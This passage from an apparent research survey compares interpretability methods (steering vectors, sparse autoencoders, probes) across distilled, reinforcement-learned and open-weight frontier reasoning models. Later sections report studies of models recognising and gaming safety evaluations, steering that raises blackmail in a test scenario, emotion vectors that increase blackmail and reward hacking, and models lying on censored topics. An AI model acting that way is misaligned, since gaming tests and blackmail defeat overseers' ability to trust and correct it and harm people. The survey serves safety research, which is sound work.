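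The ICML 2026 version added four Open-Reasoner-Zero models, bringing the total to nine pairs. On average, steering recovered about 76% of the gap for the reinforcement-learned models and about 11% for the distilled ones. These results undercut the earlier suggestion about distillation and support the narrower claim that reinforcement learning mostly taught these models when to use steps their base models could already perform, while distillation added something the steering vectors couldn't bring out.

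The two averages separate distilled from reinforcement-learned models less cleanly than they appear to, because the 11% figure fits only if QwQ-32B is grouped with the four distilled models, which alone average about 8.5%. That would put QwQ-32B at roughly 20%, although it had the highest recovery in the October version. If QwQ-32B does belong with the distilled models, the important difference may be whether a model imitated long reasoning at any stage, not whether it had reinforcement learning. Models fine-tuned on long reasoning before reinforcement learning would then be closer to QwQ-32B than to Open-Reasoner-Zero.

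All four models behind the 76% also share a training recipe and the Qwen2.5 family of base models, so their four sizes don't provide four independent results. A different base model or much longer training could change the result. The largest of the four has 32 billion parameters, and recovery among the distilled models rises with size, so the difference between the two groups might shrink in larger models.

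High recovery is also stronger evidence than low recovery. If steering works, the base model must have had much of the ability already, but steering can fail because the ability is missing or because the vectors are poor. Open-Reasoner-Zero's reasoning developed from its base model's own writing, whereas a distilled model writes like DeepSeek-R1, so the vectors for a distilled model have to change the base model's behavior more. A useful control would be to fine-tune Qwen2.5 on text written by Open-Reasoner-Zero and repeat the test. If recovery stayed near 76%, the style of the text would explain the difference in recovery better than the training method.

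Other checks in the later version support the scores more strongly than the categories. The language model that graded answers agreed closely with a human grader (a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement). A human who labelled the 15 categories for the 7B Open-Reasoner-Zero model without seeing the automatic labels matched eight exactly and six partly. Retraining that SAE with five seeds produced matching features 93% of the time, counting a cosine above 0.7 as a match. But Venhoff and colleagues report that different features within one SAE often had cosines near 1. Unrelated features could therefore pass the same threshold, so the 93% needs a baseline from randomly paired features.

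### Backtracking in a distilled Llama

Distilled models often write "Wait" and try another approach, which researchers call backtracking. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for the source of this behavior in R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They ran its reasoning text through both the distilled model and its base, Llama-3.1-8B. For each model, they computed directions by subtracting the overall average activation from the average shortly before backtracking. The most effective directions came from around layer 10 of 32, about 8 to 13 tokens before the model backtracked, usually near the start of the previous sentence.

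Adding the base model's direction to the distilled model made it write "wait" and "hmm" much more often. The distilled model's own direction worked about equally well, and the two had a cosine similarity of roughly 0.74. Neither direction made the base model backtrack. Ward and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning gave an existing representation a new use. The direction doesn't directly raise the score of "wait", so it seems to represent something more abstract than the word.

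The direction is probably only one part of the mechanism. It is active throughout much of the text and doesn't track backtracking well when used as a probe. The base model's activations also came from text that the distilled model wrote, so the experiment shows that the base model represents something distinctive when it reads such passages, but not that it does so when generating its own text.

The base model's failure to backtrack seems to conflict with Venhoff and colleagues' hybrid, in which a steered base model checked its own estimate, found it too low and tried other values. The results probably differ because Ward and colleagues made their vector by subtracting one average from another, while Venhoff and colleagues optimised each vector to produce reasoning text, which is a much stronger intervention. So one steering method's failure to produce a behaviour doesn't show that the base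 model lacks it.

Ward and colleagues studied only one reasoning model, and the connection between this direction and "Wait" may come from imitating DeepSeek-R1. Reinforcement learning could instead strengthen the base model's occasional self-correction without using this direction. Repeating the experiment on Qwen2.5-7B and the 7B Open-Reasoner-Zero model would test whether it does.

### What distillation adds to the feed-forward layers

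Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, compared R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with its base, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They put the base model's feed-forward layers into the distilled model and trained a sparse network $T$ in each layer to supply the difference:

$$F_{\text{base}}(x)+T(x)\approx F_{\text{distilled}}(x)$$

Every feature in $T$ therefore corresponds to something that distillation changed. The whole adapter has about 229,000 features, and in the most closely studied version, an average of 1.4 per layer were active on each token.

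Adding $T$ made the combined model's responses as long as the distilled model's and typically recovered 50% to 90% of the gain in accuracy. Without $T$, the combined model showed little sign of long reasoning even though it had the distilled model's attention layers, so the changes to attention aren't enough to produce long reasoning in this model.

A language model classified a sample of 7,000 features by the text on which they were active. It labelled 48% as general language features, 37% as related to mathematics, science or code, and only 8.6% as related to reasoning behaviour. Hu and colleagues suggest that distillation may add more domain knowledge than reasoning mechanisms. The count is weak evidence for this because it weights every feature equally, regardless of how much each one affects the answer.

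Their study of hesitation traced words such as "wait" to two groups of features that together make up 2.4% of the adapter. One group promotes the hesitation words, and the other is active on formatting tokens in the prompt. Removing both groups cut "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 uses per 1,000 tokens and shortened responses by more than half. Accuracy fell from 26% to 20% on AIME 2025 but stayed the same on the other three tests. Adding both groups to the model without an adapter raised "wait" from near zero to 8.2 uses per 1,000 tokens, while adding them separately produced only 0.2 and 1.5. Even 50,000 random features had smaller effects.

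In one example, the model reached the correct answer, 70, and then wrote "Wait". Hu and colleagues found no meaningful contribution from the answer to this output, and no adapter features for expressing doubt or checking the result. The hesitation looks more like a habit that depends partly on the prompt format than a response to a detected mistake.

Imitation could easily produce such a habit, because the student learns to write "Wait" where the teacher did, whether or not the student has detected a problem. Reinforcement learning doesn't reward copying, but it could still strengthen a pointless "Wait" in a correct answer, because GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. Using "Wait" as a sign of doubt in a frontier system would therefore require repeating the test in a reinforcement-learned model.

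### Rank-1 adapters

In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) restricted the size of the change before training. They adapted Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct by adding the product of two vectors to each weight matrix:

$$W'x=Wx+b\,(a\cdot x)$$

The number $a\cdot x$ determines how strongly the adapter acts on a token. The adapter acts on seven matrices in each of 64 layers, so 448 such numbers describe everything it does at one position. It has less than 0.03% as many trainable parameters as the model.

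They trained it on only 1,000 reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1 and compared it with a full fine-tune on the same data:

| Test | Starting model | Rank-1 adapter | Full fine-tune | Gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 73% |
| MATH-500 | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% | 86% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% | 90% |

A very small change can therefore reproduce most of what a model learns from 1,000 examples. This is a limited test, because DeepSeek's own distillations used about 800 times as many examples and the starting model was already strong. The result doesn't show that a change this small could reproduce R1-Distill-Qwen-32B or a model trained with long reinforcement learning.

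The efficiency of rank-1 adapters probably isn't specific to distillation. John Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab reported in 2025 that such adapters could match full training in reinforcement learning on mathematics. The meaning of the adapter's activations is more likely to depend on the training text. In this model, they responded to answers, mathematical symbols and reasoning phrases more often than ordinary neurons did, and one responded to "Wait".

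An automatic judge found a single clear meaning for 22% of the adapter's 448 activations, and for 62% of the features in an SAE trained on all of them together. Their causal role is uncertain, because steering with the adapter's directions had noticeable effects only at more than 50 times their normal strength. Removing the feed-forward adapters did far more damage than removing the attention adapters, which agrees with Hu and colleagues' result. Both studies used models trained by imitation, so neither shows that feed-forward changes also matter most after reinforcement learning.

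### Answers before and after the reasoning

Lewis-Lim and colleagues compared how much different models depend on their written reasoning. They gave the models multiple-choice questions on common sense, law-school-style logic and science, and recorded each model's preferred answer before and after it reasoned. The three R1 distillations changed their answer in 65% of cases. QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B, both trained with reinforcement learning, did so in 24%, and ordinary instruction-tuned models in 25%.

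The distilled models may be unable to answer well without reasoning. If the first answer were a random guess, it would differ from the final answer 50% of the time with two options, 75% with four and 80% with five. A rate of 65% across a mixture of such tests is close to what guessing would produce. The distilled models were also much less certain at the start.

The other two models' better first answers might come from something other than reinforcement learning. Alibaba also trained Qwen3-32B to answer with its reasoning switched off, and Lewis-Lim and colleagues point out that the distilled models lacked the training on human preferences that the others received. Size matters too, because two of the three distilled models have only 7 or 8 billion parameters. The fairest comparison is between R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and QwQ-32B, which have the same size and base model.

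Lewis-Lim and colleagues also added misleading hints, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and studied cases where the model switched to the suggested answer. The smaller distilled models often became more confident in that answer as they reasoned, even when they never mentioned the hint. The reinforcement-learned models were usually confident from the start, even when they said in their reasoning that they had used the hint. A probe that predicts the final answer from the end of the prompt might therefore work in QwQ-32B but fail in a distilled model, although neither result shows how well the model represents the concept itself.

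In mathematics, the picture is different. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, stopped models partway through their reasoning and asked for the answer. Let $a(r)$ be the accuracy after a fraction $r$ of the reasoning, and $g(r)$ the share of those correct cases in which the answer already appears in the text. Their score for latent reasoning, in which a model finds the answer before writing it, is

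$$\int_0^1 a(r)\,\bigl(1-g(r)\bigr)\,dr$$

On school-level problems in English, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B scored 0.53 and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 0.57, so distillation doesn't seem to have created this ability. On competition problems, the scores fell to 0.06 and 0.04. A distilled model can therefore depend heavily on written reasoning for some tasks and much less for others.

Liu and colleagues also tested Nemotron-32B, which they describe as trained with reinforcement learning. It scored only 0.11 on the school-level problems, mainly because it often wrote the correct answer in the first fifth of its reasoning and then kept going. Their description of its training is doubtful, because the work they cite for the model appears to describe fine-tuning on solutions written by other reasoning models. If so, the comparison is between two distilled models and shows how much such models can differ,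 not what reinforcement learning does.

### Which proxy for which question

| Question | Suggested proxy | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| How does imitating long reasoning change a model? | R1-Distill-Llama-8B or R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Both have released base models and earlier findings to check |
| What does reinforcement learning change by itself? | Open-Reasoner-Zero or OLMo 3 RL-Zero | Neither had a separate imitation stage |
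| What does reinforcement learning add after imitation? | OLMo 3 Think | The developer released weights from each stage |
| Does a probe or SAE work on reasoning text in a reinforcement-learned MoE model? | gpt-oss-20b | It has both features and is small enough for most laboratories |
| What changes when the same model reasons before it answers? | Qwen3-8B if distilled, Qwen3-32B if reinforcement-learned | Users can switch the reasoning on and off |
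| Does the written reasoning determine the answer? | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and QwQ-32B | They share a base model but differ in training |

One distilled model is enough to develop a method or to support a claim about distilled models only. A claim about reasoning models in general needs evidence from both distilled and reinforcement-learned models. So does any claim about hesitation, self-correction or reliance on written reasoning, because a distilled model can copy the text of these behaviours without the computation that produced them in its teacher.

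R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, QwQ-32B and the 32B Open-Reasoner-Zero model are the most convenient set for such a test because all three are built on Qwen2.5-32B. A finding that holds in all three is a good candidate for carrying over to a frontier system. If it fails only in Open-Reasoner-Zero, imitation is the most likely source, and if it fails only in the distilled model, reinforcement learning is more likely. The models also differ in training data and length of training, so researchers should confirm either explanation by tracking the finding through the training stages of OLMo 3 Think.

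The smaller versions don't form such a set, because DeepSeek built its 1.5B and 7B Qwen distillations on Qwen2.5-Math, which had extra training on mathematics, while Open-Reasoner-Zero started from the general Qwen2.5 models. A difference between the two 7B models could therefore come from their base models, so the researcher should first run the same test on both base models.

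## Working directly on open-weight frontier-class models

The three Qwen2.5-32B reasoning models can help separate the effects of imitation from those of reinforcement learning, but all three are dense and take only text. Small proxies can't answer some questions because small models lack the behaviour being studied. *vLLM-Lens*, a post by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) about its interpretability software of the same name, gives an example. Researchers found that GLM-5 games evaluations and that Kimi K2.5 recognises them, but they didn't find the same in smaller models.

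A distilled model can also lack one of its teacher's behaviours. DeepSeek-R1 often makes false claims about topics censored in China. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, considered studying this in R1-Distill-Llama-70B, but excluded the model because it made such claims much less often than R1.

### The cost of a test

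UK AISI timed three lie-detection probes on 371 samples, using nodes with four H100 processors each. The last column is the time multiplied by the number of processors.

| Model | Processors | Time (min:s) | Processor-minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 2 | 1:58 | 4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4 | 1:56 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 16 | 3:22 | 54 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 16 | 4:26 | 71 |
| GLM-5 (8-bit weights) | 20 | 5:43 | 114 |

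Testing GLM-5 took about 29 times as much processor time as testing Gemma, but still less than two processor-hours. Getting 16 or 20 connected processors at once is harder. A researcher can develop and debug a probe on a small model, then rent the larger machine for an afternoon.

The software is a plug-in for vLLM, a program that serves language models quickly. It splits a model's layers among nodes and the matrices within each layer among processors. It handles only the residual stream, so researchers need extra code to patch an attention head or hold the router's choices fixed. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (Desai, Huang and Zhu, 2026) presents another multi-processor tool, which supports steering vectors and the logit lens (a way to turn intermediate activations into next-token predictions).

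### Three billion activations from Kimi K2 Thinking

SAEs need far more activations than probes do. In February 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire published *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, which explains how it collected enough of them from Kimi K2 Thinking, a one-trillion-parameter reasoning model. Goodfire used a modified version of SGLang, another program for serving models.

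Each node has eight processors, and each processor holds a slice of every layer's weights, so partway through a layer it has only part of the result. Goodfire therefore copied the residual stream just after the feed-forward output was added to it. By then the processors had already combined their results, so Goodfire didn't have to assemble each vector from eight pieces.

A server processes all the tokens of a prompt together (prefill), then generates new tokens one at a time (decode), which is much slower per token. Goodfire needed only prefill, because it could prepare the model's responses in advance and run them through the model as finished text. This is valid because, with causal attention, a token's activations should be the same in prefill and decode, apart from rounding. In an MoE model, rounding may occasionally change which expert the router selects when two have nearly equal scores.

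The server also joins tokens from unrelated texts into one long batch and cuts long texts into chunks. Goodfire tagged each activation with its text, chunk and position so that it could put the activations back in order. For example, with chunks of 4,096 tokens, token 500 of a text's third chunk is token 8,692 of the whole text. Tagging mistakes would be easy to miss because SAE training doesn't use the tags and would proceed normally. But anyone who named the SAE's features from the wrongly tagged passages would give them the wrong meanings.

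To keep the model running at full speed, Goodfire first copied each activation to spare memory on the same processor. One background thread then moved it to the computer's main memory, and another sorted, compressed and saved it.

With this system, one node processed 14,000 tokens per second. For three billion tokens on ten nodes, that gives

$$\frac{3\times10^9}{10\times14{,}000}\approx21{,}400\text{ seconds}\approx 6\text{ hours}$$

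or about 480 processor-hours. Goodfire estimates that a simpler method would take close to a week on the same hardware. The six hours don't include writing the responses or training the SAE.

The saved data for a single layer took up about 33 terabytes, or 11 kilobytes per token. Kimi K2 has 61 layers, so saving the data for all of them would take about two petabytes. A researcher therefore has to choose a layer before seeing which works best. Testing probes at every layer on a few thousand prompts first would make that choice safer.

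Goodfire trained an SAE on these activations and reports, in a post that also advertises jobs, that the SAE's features could steer the model's reasoning as the model wrote it. Goodfire describes the method in enough detail for engineers to judge it, but reports no reconstruction score for the SAE and no control for the steering. The post is good evidence that collecting activations at this scale is practical, but weak evidence about the quality of the features.

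### Steering DeepSeek-R1

In 2025, Goodfire released two SAEs for the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, one trained on general reasoning text and the other on mathematics. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* describes features for behaviours such as backtracking, along with two surprising findings about steering.

Steering R1 from the first token of its reasoning failed, and worked only after R1 had written an opening such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…". Goodfire suggests that R1 treats this phrase as part of the prompt, because more than 95% of its English reasoning begins with "Okay,". Goodfire also found attention sinks (defined here as tokens with unusually strong activations) near the end of the phrase instead of at the start of the response. Someone who copied the usual procedure from a proxy and saw no effect might wrongly conclude that the steered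 feature doesn't influence R1.

Goodfire also found that steering some features too strongly made R1 return to its original behaviour, and that the output became incoherent only at still higher strengths. Goodfire hypothesises that R1 detects its own confusion and corrects course. A simpler possible explanation is that strong steering changes which experts run in the MoE layers, and the new experts don't respond to the feature. Researchers could test this by repeating the experiment with the experts held fixed, or by steering R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which has no router. Goodfire hadn't studied either effect systematically. It hadn't seen them in non-reasoning models, but R1 may also differ from those models in size and architecture.

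The displaced sinks also matter for training SAEs. Activations with very large norms can dominate the training loss, so developers often exclude them. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that Google's Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2 exclude start, end and padding tokens, while Alibaba's Qwen-Scope filters out large activations without stating the exact threshold. Excluding only the start token would miss the sinks in R1's opening phrase. Filtering by norm should catch them, but then the SAE never learns to describe those tokens.

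### Downloadable SAEs

Most released SAEs are for models much smaller than R1. Gemma Scope 2 covers Gemma 3, whose largest version has 27 billion parameters. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen team, covers every layer of seven models, up to Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. It has no SAEs for Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, but four of the seven are smaller Qwen3.5 models with the same hybrid attention, and the 35B one also has MoE layers. These four are therefore closer proxies for the 397B model than Llama or Gemma.

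| SAEs | Largest model | Parts of the model covered | State of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope 2 | 27B, dense | residual stream, attention and feed-forward outputs; also transcoders | base and instruction-tuned |
| Qwen-Scope | 35B, MoE | residual stream | base, except the 27B model |
| Goodfire's R1 SAEs | 671B, MoE | one layer's activations | reasoning model |

*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes where the first two suites read activations and adds SAEs for instruction-tuned Qwen3 models. Qwen-Scope's 27B SAEs come from an instruction-tuned model and its 9B SAEs from a base model, so differences between their features could reflect training as well as size. Qwen-Scope's SAEs for MoE models also don't separate the contributions of individual experts.

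The Qwen team demonstrates steering with two examples. Suppressing a Chinese-language feature stopped a Qwen3 model from mixing Chinese into an English answer, and strengthening another feature made a story continue in classical Chinese. These examples show that steering with these features can work, but not how often it does.

### Control vectors in GLM-5

Models that recognise a safety test may behave better during it than they would in use. Researchers can check for this by steering the model away from recognising the test and seeing whether its behaviour gets worse. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* tested this on a model that its researchers had trained to behave differently under evaluation. Anthropic has used the method on its own models. In a system card passage quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, the company reports that inhibiting one vector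 associated with recognising tests moderately increased misaligned behaviour and reduced how often the model mentioned being tested.

UK AISI's Model Transparency Team repeated Anthropic's approach on GLM-5, using a scenario in which the model can resort to blackmail. The details below come from Smith's *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated summary of the team's post, so they are tentative until checked against the original.

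The team made steering vectors from pairs of contrasting texts and added them at every layer. One pair contrasted evaluation with deployment. As a control, another pair contrasted placing a book on the bottom shelf with placing it on the top shelf. The book vector changed the rate of blackmail about as much as the evaluation vector did. Steering towards "bottom shelf" usually led to blackmail, while steering towards "top shelf" led to none, and the model often stated that it was in an evaluation.

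Smith concludes that unrelated vectors are poor baselines and that laboratories should rely on them less. The opposite seems right. The control revealed that a change in blackmail after steering isn't enough to show that evaluation awareness caused it. A better test would use many unrelated vectors of the same length. If $m$ of $N$ controls have at least as large an effect as the target vector, then

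$$p=\frac{m+1}{N+1}$$

With 20 controls, the target vector's effect has to be larger than all of theirs for the p-value to fall below 0.05. One book vector can show that a large effect isn't unique to the target, but it can't show how unusual the target's effect is.

Vectors with different names can also point in similar directions. One analysis, in a discussion of *Steering towards automated grading degrades alignment*, found a high cosine similarity between vectors for different kinds of grader, and suggested that they mainly represent the presence of any grader. Researchers should therefore report the cosine similarity between each control vector and the target vector. The book vector's effect would be less surprising if that vector had a substantial component along the evaluation vector.

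According to the summary, effects in GLM-5 didn't always grow steadily with steering strength, which resembles R1's return to its original behaviour. Testing at only one strength could miss an effect in either model or get its sign wrong.

The choice of model matters too. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports evaluation-awareness rates of 60% for Kimi K2.6, 39% for GLM-5.1 and 17% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro on one version of Anthropic's misalignment test. Failing to find an evaluation-awareness direction in V4-Pro would be less informative than failing to find one in K2.6, where the behaviour is common.

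### Reading the answer during the reasoning

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, asked how early a model settles on an answer. They studied DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b on two sets of multiple-choice questions: MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, and the harder GPQA-Diamond. At each point in the reasoning, they compared three ways of predicting the final answer:

- a probe on the activations so far;
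- a prompt that makes the model answer immediately;
- another language model that reads the reasoning so far and reports whether it indicates an answer.

On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answer were far more accurate than the reader at the start. Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when the model seems to have reached its answer but continues as if still working it out. To measure this, they compared how fast the probe's and the reader's accuracy rose. The difference in slope for R1 was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For gpt-oss, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so the claim that reasoning on hard questions is genuine fits R1 much better than gpt-oss.

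"Performative" is also a strong word for this result, because a model that starts with the right answer may still use its reasoning to check that answer. To show that the reasoning had no effect, researchers would have to change it and measure whether the answer or its reliability changed.

Linear probes on single tokens scored near chance, while attention probes, which combine information from all the tokens so far, worked well. Someone who had tried only linear probes could have blamed the failure on R1's size or architecture.

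The same test shows that R1's distillations could be misleading proxies for it. On MMLU-Redux, the probe reached high accuracy early in R1's reasoning. In the 7B, 14B and 32B distillations, its accuracy stayed roughly level and rose only near the end, and in the 1.5B version it began near chance. Boppana and colleagues attribute the trend to size, since larger models know more answers from memory. But R1 also differs from its distillations in its MoE layers and in how it learned to reason. Comparing the models only on questions they answer equally well without reasoning would remove much of the effect of knowledge.

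Boppana and colleagues also checked whether backtracking and sudden realisations reflect real uncertainty. They labelled an R1 response as confident if the probe stayed at 90% or higher throughout. Confident responses contained 0.020 such moments per step, compared with 0.045 in the others. The abstract's claim that these moments occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe is too strong. If responses of both kinds had the same number of steps, about a quarter of the moments would fall in the confident ones.

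Even so, this differs from what Hu and colleagues found in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, where "Wait" looked more like a habit than a reaction to doubt. The teacher's hesitation may carry information that the student's lacks, although the two studies used different methods. Even in the large models, it was unclear whether reconsiderations came before or after changes in the probe's output, and the order depended on how the researchers defined a change. Reconsiderations tended to follow these changes in R1 on MMLU-Redux but seemed to precede them in gpt-oss, so one frontier-class model can be an unreliable proxy for another.

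### Honesty methods that carried over

Casademunt and colleagues developed methods on small models and then tried them on large ones. They had GPT-5.2 generate 960 questions on topics such as the Tiananmen Square protests and kept the 100 that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately. They used ten to tune the methods and 90 to test them, scoring the answers against more than 1,500 facts. Their main models, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, often gave false answers but sometimes true ones, which is evidence that they knew the facts.

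Two of the best methods changed only the prompt. One removed the usual chat format and had the model continue a document in which an "unbiased AI" answers the question. The other put 16 truthful answers to unrelated questions before the actual question. Both methods also worked on DeepSeek-R1, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which all had honesty scores below 30% without them.

This is encouraging evidence about prompts, but not about whether interpretability findings carry over. Casademunt and colleagues did not apply steering or fine-tuning to the three large models because of their size, and they tested lie-detection probes only on the two Qwen3 models. They trained the probes on pairs of identical answers, one given after an instruction to be truthful and the other after an instruction to be deceptive. The probes nearly matched the 8B model's own judgement of its answers but did worse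 than the 32B model's. UK AISI's timings suggest that running such probes on the large models would now take minutes.

The prompts' success is also weak evidence about an internal honesty mechanism. Filling the context with ordinary chat unrelated to truthfulness helped too, so the prompts may work mainly by weakening the censorship.

### Low-precision weights and missing base models

Developers store large models with fewer bits per parameter to save memory. DeepSeek-V4's experts use a 4-bit format, FP4, according to LMSYS (2026). If all 1.6 trillion parameters of V4-Pro used four bits, they would take up 0.8 terabytes, compared with 3.2 terabytes at the usual 16 bits.

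Using 4-bit weights does little harm to a probe, because the released model's own activations come from those weights. It matters more when a researcher edits the weights, because FP4 can represent only a few values, such as 2, 3, 4 and 6, which a shared scale factor then multiplies. If an edit changes a 3 to 3.1, rounding changes it back to 3.

Removing a refusal direction from a weight matrix changes each weight only slightly. With vectors of 7,168 numbers, a typical weight changes by roughly $1/\sqrt{7168}$, or 1.2%, of the weights' usual size, so rounding back to low precision would erase most of the edit. Researchers can instead remove the direction from the activations, or keep the edited matrices in 16 bits. They also need higher precision to compute gradients reliably. If someone else compressed the model after its release, researchers should first repeat a few measurements on the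 original weights.

A missing base model is harder to work around. Researchers can compare R1 with DeepSeek-V3-Base, which DeepSeek trained it from, but OpenAI has released no base model for gpt-oss-120b or gpt-oss-20b. Comparing either one with another developer's base model would mix the effects of post-training with those of different pretraining data and architecture.

### What a probe reads in DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3

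Goodfire's capture point works because Kimi K2 Thinking has one residual vector per token. Two of the newest open-weight families don't.

| Models | Path between layers | What a layer receives |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 and K2.5, GLM-5, gpt-oss, Qwen3.5 | one residual stream | the sum of all earlier outputs |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro and V4-Flash | hyper-connections: four parallel rows | its own mixture of the rows |
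| Kimi K3 | attention residuals | its own selection from earlier layers |

According to DeepSeek's model card, the whole V4 series uses hyper-connections. V4-Flash's four rows hold 16,384 numbers per token, and V4-Pro's hold 28,672. A probe on the sum of the rows, the nearest equivalent of an ordinary residual stream, can miss information that the layers use.

Suppose an early layer writes +3 along a concept's direction into row 1, and a later layer writes −3 into row 2. Without any remixing, the rows then hold (3, −3, 0, 0). A layer that reads the rows with weights (0.8, 0.1, 0.05, 0.05) receives 2.1, and another with weights (0.1, 0.8, 0.05, 0.05) receives −2.1. Both signals are strong, but the rows sum to zero, so the concept seems absent from the sum.

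A researcher should therefore fit the probe three times on the same examples, using the sum, the layer's input and all four rows. If only the probe on the sum fails, the concept is still present and the researcher was reading the wrong quantity. The probe on all four rows needs more labelled examples because it has four times as many weights. Training an SAE on all four rows also takes more storage. At the same compression as Goodfire's data, three billion tokens from one layer of V4-Pro would take up about 132 terabytes.

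Kimi K3 causes a different problem for steering. In simplified form, layer $l$ receives

$$h_l=\sum_{i<l}\alpha_{l,i}\,o_i$$

where $o_i$ is the output of an earlier layer and $\alpha_{l,i}$ is the weight that layer $l$ gives it. A vector $v$ added to $o_i$ reaches layer $l$ as $\alpha_{l,i}v$. If the weight is 0.02, only 2% of the vector arrives, whereas an ordinary residual stream would pass on all of it. Steering at one layer could therefore fail even with the right direction. Adding the vector to the input of each later layer would test this.

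The internal studies described here used R1, gpt-oss, GLM-5 and Kimi K2 Thinking, which all have ordinary residual streams. *DeepSeek V4 Arch Train* (2026), a set of unofficial notes, says that V4 keeps V3's backbone but replaces nearly every important component built on it. R1 shares V3's architecture, so even a finding from R1 needs to be retested in V4.

### The remaining distance to closed systems

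On cyber tasks, UK AISI found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag was six to ten months. Import AI (2026) reports that on 70 narrow tests, GLM-5.2 came closest to Claude Opus 4.6, released 4.3 months earlier, and V4-Pro fell between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. On a longer simulated attack, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a lag of just under seven months.

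UK AISI and its American counterpart jointly assessed Kimi K3, a later model, in July 2026. They found that it still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive cyber tasks, though it did better than GLM-5.2 (The Decoder, *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*). The assessment doesn't convert that margin into months, and none of these figures measures the lag in other areas.

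The lag in months between closed and open-weight models helps predict when a behaviour that requires a certain level of ability might appear in an open-weight model, but it is a poor guide to whether the same circuit produces that behaviour. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 may score alike on cyber tests even if their attention layers, experts and training differ. Outsiders can compare the two models' answers, but only Anthropic can run the same probe or patch inside Opus.

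## Findings from closed frontier models repeated in small open ones

Anthropic publishes some of what it finds inside Claude, and outsiders can look for the same things in models they can download. Repeating a study this way changes every architectural and training feature at once. For example, the base version of Gemma-2-27B is dense, takes only text and has had no reinforcement learning. If a finding about Claude also holds there, it doesn't depend on mixture-of-experts layers, training on images or reinforcement learning. If it doesn't hold, the cause could be any of the differences between the models or a mistake in the repetition, as with other failed transfers.

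Frontier findings that repeat in proxies are also weak evidence that proxy findings hold in frontier systems. Suppose researchers have 100 findings about proxies and 10 about Claude, and 9 of them hold in both. Then 90% of the Claude findings hold in proxies, but only 9% of the proxy findings hold in Claude. The second figure matters because a design that works in a proxy can fail in a frontier system. The probe design that ranked first on Gemma 2 9B, for example, missed most long attacks in Gemini.

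### Emotion vectors

In *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic found 171 directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, one for each of 171 emotion words. Claude first wrote 205,200 short stories in which a character feels one of the emotions. For each emotion $e$, the researchers averaged the residual stream over its stories to get $u_e$, starting at the 50th token, and then computed

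$$v_e=(I-PP^\top)(u_e-\bar u)$$

where $\bar u$ is the average over all emotions. The columns of $P$ are the main directions of variation in emotionally neutral text, so multiplying by $I-PP^\top$ removes them.

The largest axis of variation among the 171 emotion vectors matched human ratings of valence (how pleasant an emotion is), and the second matched arousal (how intense it is). Steering with the vectors changed Claude's preferences and made blackmail and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) more common.

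Two studies looked for the same geometry in open models. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) used every setting Anthropic had disclosed and 205,200 new stories written by Claude. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) used far fewer stories, written by the two open models themselves. The table gives correlations with human ratings.

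| Model | Stories | Layer | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 205,200 | about two-thirds depth | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Gemma-2-27B, base | 205,200 | 31 of 46 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Apertus-8B | 1,539 per set | best of 31 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 1,539 per set | best of 40 | 0.83 | 0.41 |

The valence result clearly carries over. If the vectors had nothing to do with valence, even the best of 40 layers would reach a correlation of only about 0.2 by chance. But the order of the four models means little, because the correlations are imprecise. According to Hollowell, Anthropic's comparison covered 45 emotions, and a correlation of 0.81 from 45 items has a 95% interval of roughly 0.68 to 0.89. The correlations in the last two rows are also raised by choosing the best layer and the better set of stories, separately for valence and arousal.

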